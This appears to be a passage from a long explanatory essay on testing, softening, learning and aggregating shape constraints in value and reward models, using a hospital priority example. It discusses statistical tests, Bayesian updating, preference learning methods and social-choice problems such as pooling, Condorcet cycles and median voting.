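| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 1,054,624 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |

On average, constraints in the expected directions reduced performance by 0.9%, compared with 8.6% for reversed constraints. The largest loss would lower a model's AUC from 0.86 to 0.68, halving its advantage over guessing.

Even constraints that look correct can do more harm than AUC shows, because AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases. On the Polish data, imposing the expected directions worsened the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, by about 13% in all three libraries. The benchmark attributes this to the large number of constraints, 41, for a dataset of this size, but some of the directions could also be wrong.

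A reversed constraint hurts performance because it usually forces the model to ignore the feature. Comparing the drops in performance under the expected and reversed constraints therefore shows which direction the data support and how much the model needs the constrained features. Where the two drops are similar, as on the German and Polish data, the features may matter little, some expected directions may be wrong, or there may be too few cases to tell. The German test set had only 300 cases, and neither drop was statistically distinguishable from zero.

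The large gaps on the Taiwanese, Give Me Some Credit and Lending Club data are weaker evidence for the benchmark's choice of directions than they look, because its author had already checked those directions against the training data. The diagnostic also gives only one figure per dataset, so it cannot identify a single wrong direction among 41.

### When the labels share the bias

The diagnostic fails when a builder adds a constraint to correct a bias in the labels. Suppose the hospital trains its model on surgeons' past decisions, and the surgeons avoided very sick patients to protect their published survival rates. In 100 pairs of otherwise identical patients, they operated on the sicker patient first only 40 times.

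A model that must never score the sicker patient lower can at best score both patients equally, so it gets about half of the pairs right. With the constraint reversed, it can score the healthier patient higher and get 60 right. By this test, the hospital's constraint points the wrong way, even though the hospital added it to remove the surgeons' bias toward healthier patients. Testing on new cases does not help if the same surgeons judged them.

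The drop in the model's fit to the labels when a constraint is added measures how far the constraint conflicts with them. In credit scoring, the label records whether someone defaulted, so a large conflict is a good reason to doubt the constraint. The hospital has no such record of who ought to have gone first. It could collect new judgements from people who do not share the surgeons' incentive, such as patients or doctors who do not operate. If these people also put the healthier patient first, the hospital has a better reason to doubt its constraint.

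### Testing for a shape

A statistical test can show whether chance alone could explain an apparent dip in the score. In *Testing Nonparametric Shape Restrictions*, Komarova and Hidalgo (2020) hypothesize that the function has the required shape and reject this hypothesis only if the data would be surprising if it were true. They approximate the function with a B-spline, a weighted sum of small overlapping bumps, so the required shape becomes a condition on the weights. For example, if the function must rise, the weights must not fall from left to right.

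The test then adds up the fitted curve's errors from the lowest severity to the highest. If the shape holds, the running total varies randomly. If people's judgements dip where the curve cannot, errors of the same sign accumulate and the total moves further than chance would explain. Komarova and Hidalgo transform the total so that its distribution is known in large samples, and use resampling in small ones. The same method can test for diminishing returns or for a single peak, though for a peak the builder has to know or estimate where it is.

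Failing to reject a constraint does not show that it is true. Suppose a model assumes that people give sicker patients higher priority, but above severity 90 only 40% of people would put the sicker of two patients first. A simple one-sided test at the 5% level would detect this violation only 13% of the time with 20 independent judgements, and about 86% of the time with 200. Tests are therefore weakest where data are sparse, which is also where constraints are most useful.

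### Putting a probability on the constraint

A Bayesian test gives the probability that the constraint is true, while failing to reject the constraint in a classical test does not. Scott, Shively and Walker (2014), in *Nonparametric Bayesian testing for monotonicity*, point out that the prior must give monotone functions some probability. A common prior for smooth curves treats the slope as a continuous random walk, which almost surely takes negative values somewhere, so this prior gives monotone functions zero probability.

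Scott and colleagues treat the first point where the slope reaches zero as a separate unknown. If that point lies beyond the range of the data, the function rises throughout that range. The builder can therefore set the prior probability of monotonicity directly, for example at one half.

The data then change the odds through the Bayes factor, which compares how probable the data are, on average, under monotone and non-monotone functions:

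odds after the data = odds before the data × Bayes factor

Suppose the hospital is 90% confident in the constraint that sicker patients should go first, even at the top of the scale. It asks 17 people to choose between two otherwise identical patients with severities of 85 and 95, and only 5 choose the sicker one. Assume that the share of people who would choose the sicker patient is equally likely to be anywhere from 50% to 100% if the constraint is true, and anywhere from 0% to 50% if it is false. The answers are then about 20 times as probable if the constraint is false. The odds in its favour fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 20, so its probability falls from 90% to 9/29, or about 31%.

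A conventional test would not reject the constraint based on these answers, because an evenly divided population would produce 5 or fewer such choices 7% of the time. The starting point also matters, since a hospital that began 99% confident would still be 83% confident.

The result also depends on what each hypothesis predicts. If the hospital thinks a true constraint would lead at least 60% of people to choose the sicker patient, the answers favour the constraint being false by about 130 to 1, and the probability that it is true falls to 0.06. Scott and colleagues warn against vague priors for this reason. A prior that spreads its probability over non-monotone functions with implausible dips makes any realistic data improbable under those functions, so it favours monotonicity by default. The problem fades with enough data, and they prove that under certain conditions the Bayes factor eventually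 supports the right hypothesis.

### Letting the data override the constraint

A hospital that still half-believes in the constraint can soften it. In the example with 17 people, let the model pay a penalty of λ for each point by which the sicker patient scores below the healthier one. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the fitted share who choose the sicker patient is then

(5 + λ) / 17

until it reaches one half. A λ of 2 therefore has the same effect as two people changing their answers, and raises the share from 29% to 41%. At 3.5 the two patients tie, and a larger λ changes nothing further.

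If the hospital asks 170 people and 50 choose the sicker patient, a λ of 3.5 raises the share only from 29% to 31%. The hospital wants this small effect if its constraint is wrong, but it is a weakness if the labels are biased. In the surgeons example, a λ of 10 would be enough to produce a tie with 100 decisions, but 10,000 decisions with the same bias would require a λ of 1,000.

The hospital can also use its prior by averaging two predictions. Given the 17 answers, the expected share is 55% if the constraint is true and 30% if it is false. Weighting these by 0.31 and 0.69 gives 38%. Like the penalised model, the averaged one does not guarantee that the sicker patient will score at least as high.

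Decision analysts have built similar penalties into UTA. In *Learning MR-Sort Models from Non-Monotone Data*, Minoungou, Mousseau and colleagues (2021) describe a variant called UTA-NM, which lets curves change direction but penalises their shape to prevent overfitting. In *An incremental preference elicitation-based approach to learning potentially non-monotonic preferences*, Li, Zhang and Pedrycz (2024) take the curves that fit best and choose those with the smallest total change in slope. This discourages zigzags without favouring either direction.

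### Learning a direction or a peak

The hospital can try to learn a direction instead of assuming it. Minoungou and colleagues do this for majority-rule sorting (MR-Sort), a model that places options in ordered categories. In the simplest case, a patient is urgent if the criteria on which they reach the required level have a combined weight that meets a threshold. If the weights are 0.5 for severity, 0.3 for waiting and 0.2 for expected benefit, and the threshold is 0.6, a patient must reach the required level on severity and at least one other criterion.

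Normally, each criterion has one limit, such as a severity of at least 60. Minoungou and colleagues allow two, such as 60 and 90, so that the sickest patients can fail on severity. They use a mixed-integer program to find the weights, limits and threshold that reproduce the most of a doctor's past sorting decisions. The program also determines whether each uncertain criterion rises, falls, has a peak or has a valley. A severity between 60 and 90 is the same as a distance of at most 15 from 75, so the program can treat a peak as a criterion on which a smaller distance is better. A rising criterion is a peak whose upper limit lies beyond the data.

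In simulations with 200 sorted examples and no errors, the learned models placed about 93% of new cases correctly but were much worse at recovering the shapes. With nine criteria, they identified the right shape 55% of the time when one criterion's shape was unknown and 35% when four were, compared with 25% for guessing. Success also depended on a criterion's weight, ranging from 44% for the least important criteria to 78% for the most important. A model can therefore predict well while getting the direction wrong on a criterion that rarely decides the outcome.

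Computation is another limit. With nine criteria, 91 of 100 runs finished within an hour when one shape was unknown, but only 28 finished when four were unknown. The accuracy figures leave out the unfinished runs, which were probably the harder ones.

A test on real patients shows how much the learned model depends on the examples. Anaesthetists had graded 898 patients' fitness for surgery, and Minoungou and colleagues expected the program to learn that blood glucose is best in the middle of its range. After more than 40 hours, it produced a model in which lower glucose was always better. The model reproduced 99.4% of the grades, because many patients with low glucose had good grades.

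Minoungou and colleagues then removed 97 patients who had normal glucose but poor grades, and got the same result. The program found a peak, between 0.93 and 1.18 grams per litre, only when they also removed the patients with low glucose and good grades. By then they had removed 274 patients, all evidence against the expected shape. This shows that the program can represent a peak, but not that it would have discovered this one. Similarly, the hospital could learn that priority falls above severity 90 only if its doctors had sorted enough patients in that range and treated them differently because of their severity.

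### Choosing informative questions

If examples are scarce, the hospital can choose which patients to ask about. Suppose a doctor has called a patient with severity 80 urgent, the highest category. Under the constraint that higher severity never lowers a patient's urgency, an otherwise identical patient with severity 98 must also be urgent, so asking about them would waste the doctor's time. Without the constraint, that patient is one of the most useful to ask about.

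Li and colleagues automate this choice for an additive model like UTA's, but without fixed directions. For each option the decision maker has not yet sorted, their method refits the model with each possible answer in turn. Most versions then ask about the option whose possible answers differ least in how well they fit. In most of their simulations, this produced more accurate models than random questions did. They also tested the method on options from nine real datasets, but random value functions supplied the answers, so these tests do not show how well it learns real people's directions.

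In a small credit-rating example with 20 firms, the method started with the categories of 4 firms and then received those of 8 more that it selected. Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.65, against 0.50 for a version with monotone curves. These figures correspond to 13 and 10 of the 20 firms, so they seem to include the 12 whose categories were already given. The three-firm difference could therefore reflect a closer fit to those 12 rather than better predictions for the other 8.

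The learned curves also give reason for caution. As a firm's cash rose relative to its assets, the learned value went from 0 to 0.84, down to 0.35, up to 0.90 and finally to 1. A lender would probably struggle to defend that pattern. The model had to set 15 points on its curves from only 12 answers, and without constraints on direction, little prevented the curves from zigzagging.

### Recommending only what every compatible function supports

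All these methods settle on one function, even if many others also fit the answers. Robust ordinal regression, which Li and colleagues mention as an established alternative, keeps every value function that fits and recommends A over B only if A scores higher under all of them. To check this, the analyst uses linear programming to find A's smallest lead over B across those functions. If that lead is positive, A scores higher under every one.

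In the UTA example, a doctor ranked B (severity 50, 26 weeks' wait) above A (severity 100, no wait), A above C (severity 0, 52 weeks) and C above D (severity 50, no wait). Suppose the hospital keeps the constraint on waiting but drops the one on severity. A ranks above D and differs from D only in severity, so a severity of 100 must be worth more than 50. B ranks above C despite a shorter wait, so a severity of 50 must be worth more than 0. Every compatible additive function therefore rises from 0 to 50 to 100, even without the severity constraint.

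But if the severity curve has another breakpoint at 90, the doctor's answers give no information about the curve's height there. Functions compatible with those answers can rank a patient with severity 90 either above or below an otherwise identical patient with severity 100. The hospital would have to leave this pair unranked or ask the doctor about it, whereas the constraint would have settled the ranking without another question.

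*Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2022) also drops the assumption that the model is additive. Each option has yes-or-no attributes, and its score is the sum of values for single attributes and, where the answers require it, for groups of attributes. In one example, four attributes are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, but having the first three together subtracts 10, much as tasty ingredients can make a disgusting dish. The method looks for the simplest sets of groups that can explain the answers, combines them into one model, and makes a prediction only if all values that fit the answers lead to the same one.

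In simulations, the cautious method made fewer predictions than two methods that commit to a single function, but a larger share of its predictions were correct. When attributes interacted strongly, it needed more answers before it could predict much. The simulations used only five attributes, which gave 32 possible cases, and the learner could see up to 25 of them. Gilbert and colleagues do not test how many cases the method would leave undecided with the dozens of attributes a reward model might use.

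If the hospital leaves out a constraint in case it is wrong, it has to ask more questions. On its grid of five severity levels and five waiting levels, the two constraints together settle 200 of the 300 pairs before anyone answers a question. Without the constraint on severity, only 50 pairs are settled, all between patients who are equally ill. If the model is additive, four comparisons between neighbouring severity levels can restore the other 150, provided that every answer favours the sicker patient. If the effect of severity may depend on waiting time, the hospital has to repeat these comparisons at each waiting level, which takes 20 answers in total.

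If the hospital is willing to assume that the severity score has at most one peak, then in an additive model it needs to compare only the top two levels to check whether the score always rises with severity. If the sicker of those two patients should go first, the score rises across all levels, because it cannot have peaked earlier. If not, at most two more comparisons will locate the peak, but the order of levels on opposite sides of it may remain unknown. Each comparison needs enough people to outweigh their errors, and if the answers are split because people hold different values, asking more people will not settle the direction.

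## What happens when people disagree about a constraint?

The hospital's doctors could disagree about age because they disagree about medicine or because they have different values. Suppose one doctor puts a 50-year-old before an 80-year-old because she expects the older patient to recover less well. Follow-up data could show that she is wrong. Another doctor makes the same choice because the older patient has already had thirty more years of life. He could accept every fact about recovery and still disagree with a colleague who thinks the oldest should come first.

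The hospital can separate factual disagreement about recovery from disagreement about values by asking about pairs of patients with the same stated benefit from surgery. Any disagreement that remains should then be mostly about values.

A split can also come from mistakes. Suppose 60% of answers favour the older of two patients. Every doctor might lean slightly towards the older patient and pick the younger one 40% of the time, or 60% of doctors might always favour the older patient and 40% always the younger. The hospital can distinguish these cases by asking everyone twice. In the first case, doctors will repeat their answer only 52% of the time, while in the second they always will.

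Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report that one comparison per person cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per person are enough under fairly mild conditions. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of how people label hateful and offensive posts, has a similar problem with three labels per post, because a 2–1 split could mean that one person misread the post rather than disagreed.

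Many methods assume disagreement is error. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) tested its method on 100 simulated judges who made mistakes or were short-sighted, but whose answers all came from the same true reward. A method designed to recover that reward would treat the doctors who favour younger patients as unreliable.

### What pooling hides

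Suppose 60% of doctors add 1 point to a patient's score per decade of age, and 40% subtract 1. The average slope is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2

A constraint that the score must rise with age fits this average but is wrong for 40% of the doctors. A statistical test on the pooled data would not reject the constraint, and more data would only make the estimate of +0.2 more precise. The direction of the average also depends on which doctors the hospital asks. If it drew 20 at random from this population, there would be a 13% chance that most of them favoured younger patients.

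Pooled comparisons may not even show the hospital whether the average slope is positive or negative. Suppose the 40% feel more strongly and subtract 2 points per decade, so that the average slope is −0.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 48.6% of answers favour the older patient when the patients are one decade apart, but 59.6% do at five decades. The model's S-shaped curve levels off, so at large age gaps a strong preference affects the answers little more than a moderate one. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons.

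When each option has its own score and there is enough data, the pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks options by Borda count, the chance that a random person prefers the option to a random alternative from the data. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves this for people who differ in ways the data does not record. At the best fit, each option's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by Borda count.

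Pooling can therefore create a shape that few people's values have. In an example adapted from Shirali and colleagues, the doctors form three groups of equal size:

| Score for a patient aged | 20 | 50 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors who favour the old | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Doctors who favour the young | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doctors who slightly favour the middle-aged | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

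The 50-year-old has the lowest average but wins 50.3% of comparisons with each of the others, so the pooled model ranks the 50-year-old first. The model's curve peaks in middle age, although two-thirds of the doctors have curves that only rise or only fall.

The Borda count also depends on which alternatives are in the data. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising a third option's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, and collecting more data would not remove this effect.

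### Which shapes survive averaging?

If every doctor's score rises with severity, so does the average score. The same is true of diminishing returns, a limit on the slope, and a feature having no effect. A builder who knows that everyone's values have one of these properties can safely impose it on the average.

Even if each person's scores have a single peak, the average may not. Suppose half the doctors think priority should be highest at age 30 and half at 60, and each doctor's score is a bell curve with a height of 1. If the curves are narrow, with a standard deviation of 5 years, the average is 0.5 at both 30 and 60 but only 0.01 at 45. Requiring the average to have one peak would then be wrong. If the standard deviation is 20 years, the average is 0.66 at 30 and 60 and 0.75 at 45, so it has a single peak at 45, an age neither group thinks best. A builder can rely on a single peak in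 the average if everyone's curve is also concave, because a sum of concave curves is concave.

### Imposing only what everyone accepts

The most cautious response is to constrain severity and waiting time, if all the doctors accept those directions, and to leave age unconstrained. A constraint that everyone accepts only enforces judgements that everyone would make, so it is supported by unanimity, which Halpern and colleagues describe as a baseline that every standard voting rule meets.

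Under strict unanimity, however, a single doctor can block a constraint. If each of 100 doctors has an independent 1% chance of rejecting the severity constraint, the chance that all of them accept it is only 37%. And if the doctors don't agree on a direction for age, the hospital has to settle many more pairs from data.

*Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations and not their flaws, instead defends a non-negotiable floor, while acknowledging that it would rule out a great many preferences people actually have. A hospital might similarly decide that race must never affect a patient's score, whatever its respondents say. This protects patients from prejudiced judgements, but someone has to decide which constraints the floor includes, and people would disagree about whether to include one on age.

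Removing age from the model still imposes the constraint that age must have no effect, which both groups of doctors in the 60–40 example reject.

### Leaving the disputed feature free

The hospital can instead keep age in the model and estimate its direction from the data. Gaebler and colleagues did this with their two items on political arguments. They write that neither constitutions nor preference data settle whose values a model should reflect. An explicit weight at least lets people see the choice and change it.

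But an unconstrained weight still gets a sign when the model is fitted. In the 60–40 example, the weight on age would be positive, so the model would always put the older of two otherwise identical patients first. The majority would win without anyone having decided that it should. This problem did not arise in Gaebler and colleagues' experiment, because they fitted each reward to the rankings of a single language model and had no opposing judges to pool.

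If the hospital leaves age unconstrained, it could publish both the fitted weight and the share of doctors who disagree with its sign. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* warns that averaging can otherwise present a value judgement as a fact. The paper suggests that the same happens in reward models, but offers this only as a hypothesis because its evidence comes from one dataset.

### Separate models for groups or people

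If the hospital fit a separate model to each group, it could require the score to rise with age in one model and fall with age in the other, and each constraint would be right for its group. According to Halpern and colleagues, researchers typically group people by demographics or by patterns in their answers, then fit a reward model to each group. Grouping by answers seems safer here, because a doctor's own age need not determine their views on age.

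Personal models need more data than most people provide, so many methods describe each person by a few numbers within a shared model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses one that uses ideal points, an idea from political science in which people prefer options closer to their own ideal. For age, each doctor's ideal would be a single number, the age at which they think priority should be highest. If doctors treat equal distances above and below the ideal alike, one who prefers a 40-year-old to a 60-year-old must have an ideal below 50. Six well-chosen questions would then narrow the ideal from a range of 70 years to about one year, provided that the doctor makes no mistakes.

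The hospital needs to know which answers came from the same doctor. *Distributional Preference Learning* proposes a method that works without this information by giving each option a spread of scores instead of one number. The spread would show that doctors disagree about 80-year-olds. But *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) objects that such a model doesn't record who holds which view, so the hospital couldn't tell whether the doctors who give 80-year-olds a high score are the ones who give 20-year-olds a low score. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) looks for ways to learn from anonymous answers and still adapt to individual users.

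Shirali and colleagues point out that training and storing a separate reward model for each person takes a lot of resources. Halpern and colleagues add that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. The hospital's main difficulty is that it has only one waiting list, so it cannot use a different order of patients for each person's view, the way a chatbot can give different users different answers.

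The hospital therefore has to combine the models. If the two groups' scores are on a common scale, averaging them gives a slope of +0.2, so older patients go first again. The hospital could instead maximise the score of whichever group is less satisfied. But comparisons don't determine the zero point of each group's scores, and adding a constant to one group's scores can change which group counts as less satisfied. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted average gives an order that doesn't depend on where the zero points are set. They favour weighting each person equally, since any other weighting needs a strong justification.

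A lottery would preserve some of the disagreement. For each operating slot, the hospital could use the older-first model with 60% probability and the younger-first model with 40%. Halpern and colleagues list this kind of sampling as one way to use a set of reward models, and note that it may be particularly valuable in creative work. Patients may find sampling harder to accept when it determines their place in the queue.

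### Letting a procedure decide

The hospital could also let a committee or a public vote decide the direction and then impose it as a hard constraint. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) describe aggregating values as a normative and social choice problem as well as an optimisation problem. They argue for systems in which the parties can negotiate. In their city planning example, residents, developers and campaigners explain their needs, discuss a first plan and propose changes, and the planner then revises it.

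People who negotiate can find options they would miss by fitting a slope. The doctors might agree to use age only as a tie-breaker, or only for patients under 18. But negotiation takes time, its outcome depends on who takes part, and the hospital may have to repeat it if values change. Those who lose still have to live under a constraint they reject, but a legitimate procedure gives them a public decision that they had a chance to influence and can try to reverse.

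Even a fair vote can fail to produce an answer. Suppose three equally large groups of doctors rank three policies:

| Group | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Older first | Ignore age | Younger first |
| 2 | Ignore age | Younger first | Older first |
| 3 | Younger first | Older first | Ignore age |

Two-thirds of people prefer "older first" to "ignore age", two-thirds prefer "ignore age" to "younger first", and two-thirds prefer "younger first" to "older first". This is a Condorcet cycle, so whichever policy the hospital adopts, a majority would prefer another.

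### When agreement on shape prevents cycles

The cycle depends on group 3, which ranks "younger first" highest, then "older first", then "ignore age". The policies can be ordered on a line from "older first" through "ignore age" to "younger first". The other two groups have single-peaked preferences on this line, meaning that each has a favorite policy and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. If group 3 instead preferred "ignore age" to "older first", "ignore age" would beat both alternatives.

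The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that this holds generally. If an odd number of voters all have single-peaked preferences along the same line, majority voting produces no cycles, and the median voter's favourite beats every other option. It beats any option to its left because the median voter and everyone whose favourite lies further right prefer it, and together they are a majority. The same argument works for options to its right.

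Suppose five doctors want age to add −1, −1, 0.5, 1 and 2 points per decade. The median is 0.5 and the mean is 0.3. If the last doctor exaggerates and asks for 20, the mean jumps to 3.9, but the median stays at 0.5. The hospital can therefore use the median even when the doctors disagree about the best weight, as long as each doctor likes a weight less the further it is from their favourite in either direction.

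Black's condition also affects whether a value model can represent a group's judgements. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can match every majority preference if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. It also shows that if at least three people's rankings are drawn at random from a broad family of distributions, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses being ranked grows.

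Any ranking can occur in those distributions, but a shared shape excludes most rankings. Of the 120 possible orders of five age bands, only 16 have a single peak. The peak can lie at either end, so those 16 include the order that always rises with age and the one that always falls. Doctors who disagree completely about the direction can therefore still agree that nobody should favour both the youngest and the oldest over the middle-aged. If they do agree on this, and there is an odd number of them, some value model can match the majority on every pair of patients who differ only in age.

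Avoiding cycles does not protect the minority. If 60% of doctors want +1 point per decade and 40% want −1, the median is +1, which is further from the minority's view than the average of +0.2. Black's result also applies only when the options lie along a single line. When doctors vote on the weights for age and waiting time together, cycles can occur even if everyone prefers weights closer to their own ideal.

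Halpern and colleagues describe another way to handle cycles, called a maximal lottery. It chooses an option at random, with the probabilities set so that no other lottery would beat it in majority comparisons. In the three-group example, each policy would get a probability of one-third. Nash learning from human feedback trains language models towards the same kind of solution. But if one option beats all the others, the lottery always chooses it. In the 60–40 example, the older patient would go first every time, as under an ordinary vote.

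### Thick models of value

All these responses treat the doctors' disagreement as a difference between rankings or scores. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue that utility functions and preference orderings are the wrong representation of values. They make three main objections:

- Preferences mix values with other influences, such as addiction, fashion and social pressure. Someone who puts career before family may be ambitious or may be giving in to others' expectations, and the ordering is the same.
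- An ordering does not contain the reasons behind it. When two groups disagree, it makes a dispute that they could argue about look like a difference in taste.
- Individual preferences are a poor way to describe shared norms, such as the duties that come with a social role.

Economists have tried to correct preferences by excluding choices made under addiction or without full information. Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding which choices to exclude requires a view about values that the preferences do not provide. They also reject plain lists of principles, because an instruction such as "be helpful" does not specify how helpfulness relates to honesty or learning.

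They propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value and record how values relate to one another. One example is Moral Graph Elicitation, developed by Klingefjord and colleagues, which represents a value as the things a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. A language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants first wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have one because the Bible says so. On reflection, they cared about whether she could talk to experienced mentors and connect the decision to her own faith. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. An algorithm combines these judgements into a graph and identifies the values people consider wisest.

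In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging for settling disputed directions. However, advice to one person can often accommodate several values, whereas moving one patient up a waiting list moves another down. People could also disagree about the judgements of wisdom, since these are comparisons that an algorithm has to combine. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

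The hospital could keep its value model but replace age with features that the doctors agree on how to constrain. In interviews, the doctors who favour younger patients might turn out to care about how many years of life an operation adds, while those who favour older patients might care about how much harm a delay would do. Both groups might then accept that neither more years gained nor more harm from waiting should ever lower a patient's score. To check whether the dispute was about these two features, the hospital could ask the doctors to compare patients who differ in age but not in years gained or harm from delay. If the doctors still split 60 to 40, the disagreement is about age itself.
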